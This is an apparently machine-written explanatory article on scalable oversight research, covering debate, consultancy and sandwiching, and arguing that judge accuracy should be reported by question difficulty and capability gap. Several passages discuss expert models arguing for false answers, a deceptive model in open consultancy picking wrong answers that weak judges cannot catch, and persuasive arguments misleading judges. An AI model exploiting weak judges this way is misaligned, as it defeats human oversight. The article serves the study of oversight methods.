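# Reporting scalable oversight results by question difficulty and by the capability gap between judge and model

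## Debate, consultancy and sandwiching experiments, and what their accuracy figures measure

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more, or reasons better, than whoever checks its work. Developers usually steer language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. This method depends on raters who can tell a true answer from a false one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when raters cannot do this, training produces models that merely sound truthful.

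Most proposed scalable oversight methods have a weaker supervisor use the stronger model's abilities without trusting it. The *judge* is the weaker person or model that must decide which answer is correct. The *expert model* is the stronger model whose arguments or answers the judge sees. A *protocol* is the set of rules by which the two interact. An experiment tests a protocol on many questions and measures the judge's accuracy, which is the share of questions where the judge ends up with the right answer. Papers in this field usually lead with that figure.

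Measuring accuracy requires known answers, but scalable oversight research is motivated by questions that nobody can yet answer. Experimenters therefore choose questions that the judge cannot reliably answer but that specialists or an existing answer key can settle, and they withhold the answers until the judge has given a verdict. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) explain in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that this lets specialists catch the judge's mistakes in the laboratory, before those mistakes have consequences outside it.

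Every accuracy figure in these experiments comes from questions that some human could already answer. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, asks what happens when a model outperforms all humans at a task and there is no reference left to compare it with. Her working assumption is that techniques that have raised weaker people to the level of stronger ones in several domains have a good chance of working slightly beyond that level. That seems reasonable for a small step beyond the best humans, but none of these experiments tests it directly.

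### One debate

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one successfully. Michael and colleagues tested debate by having people, most of them from New York University's debating team, argue in place of the models. In a separate condition, they used GPT-4.

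1. The experimenters take a question from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, here science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. They keep two of the four answer options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and give each debater one of them at random.
2. The debaters read the story. The judge never does. The judge sees the question and the two options, and writes down a starting probability for each.
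3. Both debaters write an opening statement of at most 750 characters, neither seeing the other's. Up to 250 of those characters may be certified quotations from the story, which appear highlighted, so the judge knows that at least these words are genuine.
4. The judge comments or asks questions, revises the probabilities, and either ends the debate or pays a small penalty for another round.
5. When the judge stops, the latest probabilities stand as the verdict.

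The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50/50 scores −1. Moving from 80% to 90% on the correct answer adds about 0.17 points, so another round, which subtracts 0.05, is worthwhile if the judge expects to learn that much. Without the penalty, the debaters could keep quoting until the judge had seen the entire story. Each debater's score is log₂ of the probability the judge gives to that debater's assigned answer, whether or not it is correct.

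The accuracy figure is coarser than this score. It counts the debates in which the judge favored the correct side, so a verdict at 55% confidence counts the same as one at 99%.

Experimenters tend to simplify the setup when the judge is a language model. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) fix the debate at three rounds and cap the transcript at 900 words. Their model judge reads each transcript twice, with the debaters' order swapped, because such judges tend to be swayed by the order in which the debaters appear. In their basic version of debate, the judge asks no questions and picks an answer at the end.

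### Consultancy, and who picks the answer

In consultancy, the judge still sees the question and both options, but talks to only one expert, the consultant. The consultant argues for an option chosen at random, and so defends the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues double the consultant's character limits, which keeps the amount of argument per round the same as in a debate, and again let the judge decide when to stop. They meant the design as a worst-case version of RLHF, with a single expert who may be lying and no opponent to object.

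Khan and colleagues run every question twice, once with the consultant on each side, instead of choosing the side at random. If *a* is the judge's accuracy when the consultant argues for the correct answer and *b* is its accuracy when the consultant argues for the wrong one, consultancy accuracy is (*a* + *b*)/2. A judge that always believes the consultant (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) scores 50%, and so does one that never believes it (*a* = 0, *b* = 1). A judge can score higher only if it can tell honest consultants from dishonest ones.

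*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to the ordinary situation of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. In that situation, though, the model has normally chosen its answer rather than being assigned one at random. Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) describes a protocol in which the expert model chooses which side to argue and writes a justification. The judge then estimates the probability that this side is correct, and that estimate is the reward in training. After training, the expert model's choice is used as the final answer, without the judge.

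Roger argues that if the best case for the truth convinces the judge more than the best case for the falsehood, even a deceptive model earns the most reward by arguing for the truth. A commenter on the post disputes the premise because judges are non-experts, and a clever consultant can write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational as easily as a proof that it is irrational. On questions like that, a deceptive model free to choose which answer to defend could choose the wrong one every time, while a coin flip would be right half the time.

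Most experiments on open consultancy omit the training step but keep the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, reuse their ordinary consultancies, keeping only those in which the assigned answer matches the one the consultant model gives when asked the question directly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, have the expert model write its own solution to a programming or logic problem and then defend it. The judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect.

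When the expert model chooses which answer to defend, the judge's accuracy also depends on how often the model chooses correctly. If it does so on a share *q* of the questions, the judge's accuracy is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. A judge who always agrees with the model scores *q*, which is 90% if the model is right 90% of the time. In a reply to Roger, a researcher from the original consultancy experiments said the main reason for the 50/50 assignment was to make accuracies comparable between protocols and to avoid mistaking deference for supervision.

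Elasky and colleagues address the same problem by reporting macro-F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 for correct solutions is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of solutions labelled correct that were correct) and recall (the share of correct solutions that the judge labelled correct). Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the equivalent F1 for incorrect solutions. The rubber-stamping judge at *q* = 0.9 gets an F1 of about 0.95 on correct solutions and 0 on incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of about 0.47.

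The two values of *b* also describe different sets of questions. In assigned consultancy, *b* comes from every question in the set, but in open consultancy it comes only from questions that the expert model got wrong, which Kenton and colleagues suspect are harder than average.

### A sandwiching trial

Debate and consultancy both fit within a broader design called sandwiching. Cotra proposed choosing a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then finding a way for the weaker group to reproduce the stronger group's judgments. Her examples include people who cannot code supervising a coding model, and people who know only one of two languages supervising a translation model. The stronger group must not contribute until the end, when it grades the result.

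Bowman and colleagues ran a reduced version in which an answer key replaces the specialists and participants may talk to the model but not retrain it. In a trial, the participant sees a chat window and a four-option question from MMLU, a benchmark of school, university and professional exam questions. The chat assistant does not see the question unless the participant types it in. The participant can ask for definitions or reasoning, or wipe the assistant's memory and ask again to see whether the answer changes. The participant then picks an option and one of five confidence levels, and the interface shows the correct answer. For QuALITY questions, the assistant starts with the whole story in its context, and the participant has five minutes, which is not enough time to read the story.

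Here no one assigns the assistant a side, so any errors are its own. Kenton and colleagues note that this makes the setup close to open consultancy. The participants also answer questions alone, as does the model. The participants' assisted and solo questions are separate random samples of 100, so part of any difference in accuracy could come from one sample being easier.

Bowman and colleagues also excluded one participant per task whose solo accuracy beat the model's best result. The exclusion follows from the sandwiching design, which requires participants who are less capable than the model. The accuracy figures therefore describe judges selected for being weaker than the model.

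### What to compare an accuracy with

A judge's accuracy under debate means little by itself. The important figure is the *protocol effect*, which is accuracy under a protocol minus accuracy under a named comparison condition on the same kind of question. Subtracting accuracy under consultancy from accuracy under debate measures how much the opposing debater changes the judge's accuracy. Comparisons against a condition with no protocol use one of three reference points.

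*Unaided accuracy* is the share of questions that the judge answers correctly without help from the expert model. Khan and colleagues call this the naive judge, and Kenton and colleagues call it question answering without the article. A protocol that doesn't beat this figure hasn't helped the judge. Most experimenters measure it in a separate run. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instead has each judge choose an answer, read the debate and choose again, which shows who changed their mind and in which direction. A possible drawback is that people may be reluctant to change an answer they have just given.

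The judge's unaided task has to match its assisted one. Elasky and colleagues have the judge model solve each problem from scratch, but they treat the result as a measure of difficulty, because under their protocols the judge checks a proposed solution. Their closest equivalent to an unaided judge sees the problem and the proposed solution with no further argument.

*Full-information accuracy* is the accuracy the same judge achieves when given the hidden text. It applies only to experiments that hide text from the judge. It gives a realistic upper limit for that judge, who may still misread the story.

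*Expert accuracy* is the accuracy of the specialists or the expert model. Experimenters often take this figure from other sources. Bowman and colleagues use published estimates, and the one for MMLU is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do. Even a perfect reader may score below 100%, because answer keys contain mistakes. Michael and colleagues had debaters rate the official answers after each debate, counted the ambiguous ones as half right, and estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%. Some papers report *performance gap recovered*, which is a protocol's gain over unaided accuracy divided by the difference between expert and unaided accuracy.

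The low end of the accuracy scale is chance, which is 50% for a judge guessing between two options. If the judge knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so 80% accuracy corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers. With four options, 80% accuracy corresponds to knowing about 73%, so raw accuracies from two-option and four-option studies are not comparable.

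A judge who guesses between the two answers will average 50%, but one whom a skilled liar talks out of correct beliefs can score lower. Accuracy also depends on how the wrong answer is chosen. Michael and colleagues keep the most tempting one, while Kenton and colleagues draw one at random, which will often be easier to rule out.

### Two ways to make the judge weaker

The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between expert model and judge on the task at hand. Experimenters create it in two ways.

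Experimenters create an information gap by withholding a text from the judge, and they can close it at any time by handing the text over. In Khan and colleagues' main design, the judges lack the story but are otherwise about as capable as the debaters. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge rarely helps, and unaided accuracy should be close to chance. The protocol has to get the relevant passages to the judge, and it does so largely through verified quotations.

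Researchers create a skill gap by using a less able judge who sees everything the expert model sees. Kenton and colleagues have weaker language models judge a stronger one as it debates mathematics, logic and science questions. Elasky and colleagues create the gap with programming and logic puzzles. The protocol has to make reasoning checkable by a judge who could not have produced it, because there is no missing passage to reveal. The judge will also know some of the answers already, so unaided accuracy can lie anywhere between chance and the expert's level.

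Kenton and colleagues argue that the skill gap is closer to the long-run problem, since future systems will probably exceed people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in what they have read. The skill gap is also harder to measure. Carro and colleagues rely on public benchmark rankings, and others use Elo ratings or solve rates. Bowman and colleagues' timed reading task falls between a skill gap and an information gap, because the participant has the story but no time to read it.

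Whichever gap they use, experimenters usually report one average accuracy per protocol, taken over the questions and judges they chose. Readers cannot tell from that average whether debate helped on questions the judge would have missed alone or only on ones the judge could have answered alone. If the average combines results from several judges, readers also cannot tell whether a slightly weaker judge gained while a much weaker one lost. Oversight is needed most where questions are hard and the gap is wide, so experimenters need to break down accuracy by question difficulty and capability gap before anyone can say whether a protocol works there.

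## How an average over easy and hard questions hides what a protocol does

To break an average down, experimenters sort the questions into *strata*, groups of questions of similar difficulty, and compute the judge's accuracy within each one. Let wₛ be the share of questions in stratum s, uₛ the judge's unaided accuracy there, and pₛ the judge's accuracy there under the protocol. If both conditions use the same questions, the aggregate protocol effect is

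D = Σ wₛ(pₛ − uₛ)

The average weights each stratum's effect by its share of the questions. Whoever put the question set together determines those shares, so the average depends on the mix of questions as well as on the judge, the expert model and the protocol. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, derive the same identity for AI benchmarks, with a continuous difficulty scale instead of strata. The difference between two models' scores is the average of their differences at each level of difficulty, weighted by the benchmark's mix of difficulties. Two benchmarks with different mixes can therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders.

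### An invented example

Suppose half of the questions in a set are easy, 30% are medium and 20% are hard.

| Stratum | Share of questions | Unaided accuracy | Accuracy with protocol | Effect (points) | Contribution to average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 85% | 97% | +12 | +6 |
| Medium | 30% | 70% | 80% | +10 | +3 |
| Hard | 20% | 55% | 50% | −5 | −1 |
| All | 100% | 74.5% | 82.5% | +8 | +8 |

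A paper that printed only the bottom row would report a protocol that raises accuracy by eight points. That would be true, but on the hard questions, which are the reason for doing scalable oversight research at all, the judge does better without the protocol. (In a real experiment, a five-point drop on so small a stratum could easily be noise.)

The eight-point average gain also depends on the mix of questions. If the share of hard questions rises while easy and medium ones keep their five-to-three ratio, the gain shrinks and reaches zero when about 69% of the questions are hard. Beyond that, the same protocol lowers average accuracy. Someone who tests a protocol on mostly easy questions and then uses it on mostly hard ones changes the mix in this way without measuring the effect.

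### The hard share of errors

The same table implies that the unaided judge gets 25.5 out of every 100 questions wrong (7.5 easy, 9 medium and 9 hard). With the protocol, the judge gets 17.5 wrong (1.5 easy, 6 medium and 10 hard). The *hard share of errors*, which is the fraction of all errors that fall in the hard subset, rises from 35% to 57%.

The share of errors that come from hard questions can rise even when a protocol helps on those questions. It rises whenever hard errors shrink by a smaller proportion than the others. Suppose the protocol had raised hard accuracy from 55% to 60%. Hard errors would fall from 9 to 8 per 100 questions, but their share would still rise, to 52%, because easy and medium errors together fell by 55%. Hard accuracy would have to reach nearly 80% to keep the share where it started.

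The share of errors that fall on hard questions can also drop for a bad reason. A protocol that confuses judges on easy questions adds errors there, which lowers the share even if judges do no better on hard questions. Papers should therefore report the share alongside the error rate on hard questions, because only the error rate shows whether judges improved on those questions.

### Performance gap recovered

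A ten-point effect is more impressive when the expert is twelve points ahead of the judge than when the gap is forty points. Performance gap recovered adjusts for this by computing (p − u) / (e − u), where p is the judge's accuracy with the protocol, u is the judge's accuracy without it, and e is the expert's accuracy. A protocol that adds nothing scores 0%, one that brings the judge to the expert's level scores 100%, and one that makes the judge worse scores below zero.

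Suppose expert accuracy in the example is 98% on easy questions, 94% on medium ones and 85% on hard ones. The protocol then recovers 12/13 of the gap (about 92%) on easy questions, 10/24 (about 42%) on medium ones and −5/30 (about −17%) on hard ones. Over the whole set, expert accuracy is 94.2% and the protocol recovers 8/19.7 of the gap (about 41%).

That 41% is the ratio computed from overall accuracies, which weights each stratum by its share of questions multiplied by the size of its gap. Hard questions make up 20% of the questions but get about 30% of the weight, because the expert's lead is largest there. Averaging the three stratum figures by share of questions alone would give 55%. Both calculations are defensible, but authors need to state which one they used.

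The ratio becomes unstable when the expert is barely better than the judge. If the unaided judge scored 96% on easy questions and the expert 98%, a protocol that brought the judge to 97% would recover 50% of the gap. At 99% it would recover 150%, and at 95%, −50%. With 100 easy questions, one changed answer moves the figure by 50 percentage points. Unaided and expert accuracy are also estimates, so an expert who is slightly better than the judge can score slightly worse in the data. The denominator is then negative, and a helpful protocol appears harmful. The same can happen on very hard questions if the expert is guessing too. When the gap is only a few points, the difference between the judge's accuracy with and without the protocol is the safer figure.

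### Ceilings, floors and effects that cancel

A protocol cannot improve accuracy much on questions that the judge already answers correctly. If a judge scores 98% unaided on four-fifths of a question set, those questions can add at most 1.6 points to the average effect. A protocol that has no effect on them but raises accuracy by 15 points on the remaining fifth raises the average by three points, which many readers would dismiss.

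Question sets often lean towards one end of the difficulty scale. Sun and colleagues estimated question difficulty for 25 popular benchmarks from the answers of many language models. In ten of them, the questions would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the scale to be evenly spread. They recommend an even spread as a neutral default when nobody knows which difficulties matter. Oversight researchers know roughly which difficulties matter to them, so an even spread would still underweight those questions. Some difficulty levels may also have no questions, which gives them no weight in the average. In AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the five largest empty stretches cover about half of the scale. A protocol could fail completely within one of those stretches without changing the average.

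Questions at the chance floor also dilute an average. Suppose a judge guesses on 40% of two-option questions, with or without the protocol, and improves from 70% to 85% on the rest. Average accuracy rises from 62% to 71%, so a 15-point effect looks like a 9-point one. Questions at the ceiling dilute the average in the same way, but a zero effect there is little evidence about the protocol, because the judge had no room to improve. At the floor the judge had plenty of room, so a zero effect means that the protocol didn't help, unless the expert model was guessing as well.

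Opposite effects on easy and hard questions can cancel in an average. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes a parallel outside oversight, where researchers ask one model the same question many times and take the majority answer. It cites a finding that accuracy does not rise steadily with the number of attempts, because benchmarks mix easy and hard problems. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half of a set of two-option questions and 40% of the time on the other half. One attempt gives an average accuracy of 60%, and a majority vote over five independent attempts gives about 63%. With more and more attempts, the average falls towards 50%, because voting pushes accuracy towards 100% on the easier half and towards zero on the harder half.

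In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied how people check facts with an AI assistant. The task was to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. On all 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker scored 87.7% and a majority vote of unaided people scored 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people led by 71.3% to 60.5%. Because each overall score is a weighted average of the two groups of sentences, the AI must have led by about ten points on the rest. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cutoff from among those that gave the best combined accuracy on the same data, which probably inflates the people's lead somewhat, but that lead was statistically significant.

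Different groups of people then saw different parts of the AI's output on those 280 sentences. People who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdicts reached 86% accuracy where the AI was right, against 71.3% for unaided people. Where the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided people, and their overall gain was not significant. People who saw only search results and quoted evidence reached 79.3% where the AI was right and 64.0% where it was wrong, against 61.5% for unaided people where it was wrong. Their overall gain was significant. The full display helped people on some sentences and misled them on others, but a single average would have made it look useless. These results are split by whether the AI was right, though, not by how hard each sentence was to check.

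An average over judges can also hide what a protocol does. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate helped people correct their answers but did not help weaker AI models.

### When the two conditions use different questions

The identity at the start of this section assumes that both conditions have the same shares of easy, medium and hard questions. When they don't, the overall average can move in the opposite direction from the average at every difficulty level, an effect called Simpson's paradox.

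Take the unaided judge from the example, who scores 74.5% on a set that is 50% easy, 30% medium and 20% hard. Suppose a different protocol adds three points in every stratum, bringing accuracy to 88%, 73% and 58%. The experimenters happen to test it on a set that is 30% easy, 30% medium and 40% hard, where average accuracy is 71.5%. The protocol helped at every difficulty level, and the paper reports a three-point loss. The general formula separates the two causes. If vₛ is the share of stratum s in the protocol condition, then

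difference in averages = Σ vₛ(pₛ − uₛ) + Σ (vₛ − wₛ)uₛ

The first sum is the protocol effect, here +3 points. The second is the effect of changing the questions, here −6.

The mix of easy and hard questions can differ slightly between conditions by chance whenever experimenters draw a separate sample for each. Larger differences can arise when hard questions drop out of only one condition, for instance because judges run out of time or a model refuses to argue for an answer. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports simulations of the general problem in which some results for ten systems on ten questions were deleted. When deletion depended on difficulty, the correlation between the ranking by simple averages and the true ranking fell as low as 0.24, compared with a minimum of 0.77 when deletion was random. The 0.24 comes from an extreme case, with 70% of results missing and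 very large differences in difficulty, but the comparison shows that missing results distort rankings much more when they depend on difficulty.

The simplest remedy is to use the same questions in both conditions. If that isn't possible, experimenters can compute accuracy in each stratum and combine the strata using the same shares for both conditions. In the example, this gives +3 points whichever shares they pick.

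### What the 2022 sandwiching averages leave open

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of the sandwiching proposal in 2022. They hired two groups of five people through the data-labeling company Surge AI, one for the MMLU exam questions and one for the timed QuALITY reading questions. They excluded one person from each group who had done far better alone than the other four (84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY).

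| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Bowman and colleagues do not report performance gap recovered, but these figures put it at about 55% on MMLU (18.2/32.8) and about 63% on QuALITY (28.2/44.9). Neither number is very firm. The MMLU result relies on a guess that experts would score 90%. If they would score 85% or 95%, participants would have recovered 65% or 48% of the gap. Combining the four participants' answers by a confidence-weighted vote, both with and without the model, changes the results to 50% on MMLU and 83% on QuALITY.

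Very different protocols could produce the same averages and recover the same 55% of the gap. Participants might have gained 18 points at every level of difficulty, or they might have gone from 62% to 98% on the easier half of the questions while staying at 52% on the harder half. Only the uniform gain would be encouraging for oversight of stronger models.

Using different questions for the assisted and solo conditions matters less. In the invented example, replacing ten easy questions out of 100 with ten hard ones lowers unaided accuracy by three points. The imbalance would have to be much larger to produce gains of 18 and 28 points.

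A more serious doubt is whether participants supervised the model or deferred to it when they were stuck. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the MMLU conversations and found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. The difference was larger in a replication dataset and absent on QuALITY. The researchers suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the others.

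A simple calculation fits this suggestion fairly well. Someone who scores 57.2% on four-option questions by guessing when unsure knows about 43% of the answers. The model, given a plain prompt, also scored 57.2%. If participants kept the answers they knew and copied the model on the rest, and the model was as accurate on those as it was overall, they would score about 76%. They scored 75.4%. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, and participants scored 76.8%.

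This doesn't prove that the MMLU participants deferred. The questions they couldn't answer were probably harder for the model too, in which case pure deference would have scored less than 76%. Hard questions could also explain the link between long conversations and wrong answers by causing both, even if cross-examining the model helped. A breakdown by difficulty would help show whether participants merely deferred. On questions they couldn't answer alone, their accuracy should match the model's if they did, and be higher if they caught some of its mistakes.

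### Later sandwiching studies

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own, using two-option questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They chose questions on which the model was right exactly 75% of the time. In the first experiment, 192 participants scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, significantly below the model's 75%. They recovered 80% of the gap between their unaided score and the model's, but 36% of the gap between their unaided score and a perfect one, so a figure for the gap recovered means little unless the paper names the expert used as the upper end.

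Half of these participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They finished at 73%, against 69% for the others, and the planned tests found no overall benefit. But an exploratory analysis found that participants who read the arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong. Those questions made up a quarter of the total, so even a 16-point gain on them would raise the average by four points. This is the dilution problem in a real experiment, and a reader who saw only the main result would conclude that the arguments had no effect.

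*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies sandwiching to software design. Simulated non-expert users answer a series of simple questions about the website they want, and a model then writes a requirements document. The score is the share of the user's hidden requirements that the document satisfies, over 37 test cases. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the method raised the average score from 0.359 under ordinary conversation to 0.554, but the score for the product overview fell slightly, from 0.618 to 0.590. The paper breaks the scores down by document section rather than by difficulty, but the breakdown still shows a small loss that the average hides.

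The weighted-sum identity also reveals an apparent inconsistency in their GPT-5 results. The overall score rose by 0.167 compared with ordinary conversation, but the largest gain in any of the five sections was 0.128. An average with the same weights in both conditions cannot rise by more than its most improved part. Either the overall and section scores average the cases differently, or the weights changed between conditions, or one of the figures is wrong. Readers can run this check on any paper that reports both an average and its parts.

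None of these three later studies reports how the effect of assistance varied with how hard the question was for an unaided judge. Jain and colleagues come closest with their low-confidence sentences, but these are hard for the AI and not necessarily for people. Recchia and colleagues' second experiment could support such a breakdown. Each of its 106 participants answered 48 questions after reading the model's answer and doing about 20 minutes of online research, and half of the participants also received research suggestions written by the model. Participants scored 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. Questions varied about three times as much as participants did (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 on the log-odds scale used in the analysis). The statistical model allowed some questions to be harder than others but estimated a single effect of the suggestions for all of them.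 Recchia and colleagues call for research on whether oversight protocols keep working as problems get harder.

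## Choosing a measure of question difficulty

To break results down by difficulty, experimenters have to give each question a number or label that stands in for how hard it is. This *difficulty measure* only makes sense for a specified person or model doing a specified task. Licensing exam questions that many medical students get wrong can be trivial for a language model, and a question about a short story may be easy for a judge who has read the story but hopeless for one who hasn't.

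### Difficult for whom, and at what?

Answering a question, checking a proposed answer and weighing arguments about that answer are different tasks. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number can be very hard, but anyone with a calculator can check them.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared how hard problems are to solve with how hard their solutions are to check. They had 15 language models attempt 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, 64 times each, and defined a problem's difficulty by the average share of correct attempts. The same models then labelled solutions as correct or incorrect without seeing the answer key. The models recognized correct solutions less often when the problem was harder to solve. How often they rejected wrong solutions had no clear relationship with difficulty and depended more on which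 model had written the solution, because stronger models made errors that were harder to catch.

A hard subset chosen by how difficult questions are to solve will therefore contain questions on which judges tend to doubt correct answers. It may not include those on which judges accept wrong answers, and accepting a wrong answer is the more worrying mistake in oversight.

Subject matter also affects how much checking helps. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that filtering a model's answers through a second model improved accuracy more on logic and mathematics than on recall of facts. That makes sense, since a checker can retrace the steps of a calculation but has little to work through when it doesn't know a date.

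The difficulty of weighing arguments depends on the debaters as well as the question. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. Labelling a question hard because its debate misled the judge would define difficulty by the outcome experimenters want to explain. A better proxy is how accurately the judge labels proposed answers before hearing any argument. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in the three model pairings where the critic was clearly better than the judge at this labelling, and didn't help in the two where they were about equal. The judge's ability to solve the problems did not predict where debate helped. Five pairings are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that solve rates alone are a poor guide to when debate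 helps.

### Readers with and without a time limit

Many debate experiments take their questions from QuALITY-HARD, the harder half of the QuALITY reading-comprehension set. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), who built the set in *QuALITY*, wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming.

1. A writer reads a whole article or story and writes ten four-option questions about it, with a bonus for hard ones.
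2. Five people read each question and its options. They then get 40 seconds with the text, in which they may search for keywords, and five more seconds to choose an answer.
3. Three or five other people read the whole text with no time limit, answer the question, and rate how much of the text it requires and whether it has a single best answer.
4. The question enters the set if most untimed readers agree on an answer and consider the question clear. It counts as hard if most of the timed readers got it wrong.

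The set has 6,737 questions, of which 3,360 are hard. The process cost $9.10 per question, including questions the researchers later discarded. At the pay rates they report, the five timed answers account for about $1.80 of that.

Five answers make for a noisy label. If 60% of all timed readers would get a question right, a panel of five will still label it hard about 32% of the time. If every reader guesses at random, the panel will label the question easy about 10% of the time. (Mislabelling of this kind is one source of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to look less extreme on a second measurement.)

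Measured difficulty also depends on the time limit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) describes a pilot with several limits. Accuracy rose as judges got more time, and rose most when they had the passage without arguments. Some questions that are hard after 40 seconds would presumably be only moderately hard after 90, which Michael and colleagues report as the limit for that study's judges.

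Hard questions are also more likely to be flawed. When new readers answered a sample of 367 questions without a time limit, their majority answer matched the answer key on 97.0% of the easy questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. Expert accuracy is therefore lower on the hard subset, and any calculation of performance gap recovered has to take that into account.

For a judge who sees only quotations from the story, a question's difficulty probably depends on how much of the text is needed to settle it, and the timed test measures this badly. Untimed readers said 26.1% of the time that a hard question needed at least a third of the text, and 21.7% of the time that an easy one did. Michael and colleagues therefore dropped questions that needed only a sentence or two of context. Khan and colleagues required an average context rating of at least 1.5, where 1 means a sentence or two and 2 means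 a long paragraph or two. Filtering by context is sensible, but the ratings are unreliable. The median agreement between raters was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so some questions that a single quotation could settle probably got through.

### Non-experts with web access

GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions that Rein and colleagues released in 2023, measures difficulty by comparing people with different training, rather than people given different amounts of time. A question counts as hard if specialists can answer it and non-experts can't, even after searching the web. This measure suits claims about a skill gap because it screens out questions that are merely obscure.

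The method is expensive because it needs specialists in every subject the questions cover, and even specialists make mistakes. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites GPQA results in which people who had physics PhDs, or were studying for one, got up to 40% of some specialized physics questions wrong. It puts expert accuracy on GPQA at no more than 72%. When specialists miss that many questions, some of the official answers may be wrong too. Experimenters can keep only the questions on which several specialists agree with the official answer, but this also removes sound questions that are hard even for specialists.

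The human non-experts may also be a poor proxy for a model judge. A small language model can do better than a physicist with a search engine at recalling organic chemistry, yet be worse at following a long derivation.

### How often the judge and the expert model succeed alone

For most claims about oversight, the natural measure is the judge's unaided accuracy on each question. Experimenters can ask a model judge the same question many times, vary the order of the options, and record the share of correct answers. The standard error of that share is at most about 6 percentage points with 64 attempts, but can be as high as 18 with eight.

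Experimenters can't resample human judges in this way, because people remember questions. Khan and colleagues never gave a human judge the same question twice, or even two questions about the same story. For human judges, the measure of difficulty has to come from other people of similar ability.

Unaided accuracy also fails as a measure of difficulty when the experiment hides the text from the judge. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge's starting probabilities were between 45% and 55%, so ranking the questions by unaided accuracy would mostly have reflected luck.

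A judge with a low score on a question may be guessing or may hold a false belief. On a two-option question, a judge who is right in 32 of 64 attempts is probably guessing, while one who is never right has a consistent false belief that the protocol has to overcome. Pooling both kinds of question in one hard subset could hide the benefit of a protocol that helps with only one kind.

The expert model's solve rate, computed in the same way, shows whether its help is worth having. If the expert model can't solve a question either, a protocol may fail on it only because the expert doesn't know the answer. But the expert's solve rate doesn't show whether the judge needed help, since a question the expert always gets right may also be easy for the judge. So it makes sense to report results by both solve rates and to look first at the questions that the expert model usually solves and the judge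 usually doesn't.

### Contest ratings, reasoning steps and expert time

Some question sets come with difficulty labels. Competition mathematics, for example, has a rating scale from Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a training community for contest students. Existing ratings require no new labelling, but they cover only contest problems and describe difficulty for people who train for contests. Researchers now also have language models assign AoPS ratings (*RIDE*, 2025), which makes those ratings a model's guess at what people find hard.

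Counting reasoning steps also takes little effort if the question set includes written solutions. For GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, Hase and colleagues call problems with two or three steps easy, four or five medium, and six to eleven hard. Counting gives every step equal weight, so a ten-step shopping calculation is rated harder than a two-step problem that depends on a rare insight. The count may also differ between solutions to the same problem.

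Expert time is the number of minutes a specialist needs to solve the question. It is easy to explain and has no upper limit, but measuring it takes many hours. Three specialists spending two hours on each of 200 questions would need 1,200 hours. Specialists who give up leave no solution time, so the hardest questions are missing from the data unless the analysis treats them as "longer than the limit". Time also depends on tedium as well as difficulty, and a tedious calculation may be quick to check. Hase and colleagues list solution time among the things that can make a problem hard, but none of the seven measures they compare records it.

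### Panels of models and item response theory

Another approach is to have many models answer every question and see which questions they get wrong. This takes little computing if the results already exist. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, collected results from a public leaderboard for more than 4,000 models on each of six question sets. Generating new answers takes a lot of computing. Zhou and colleagues used 15 models with 64 attempts at each problem, or about 4.3 million answers in total.

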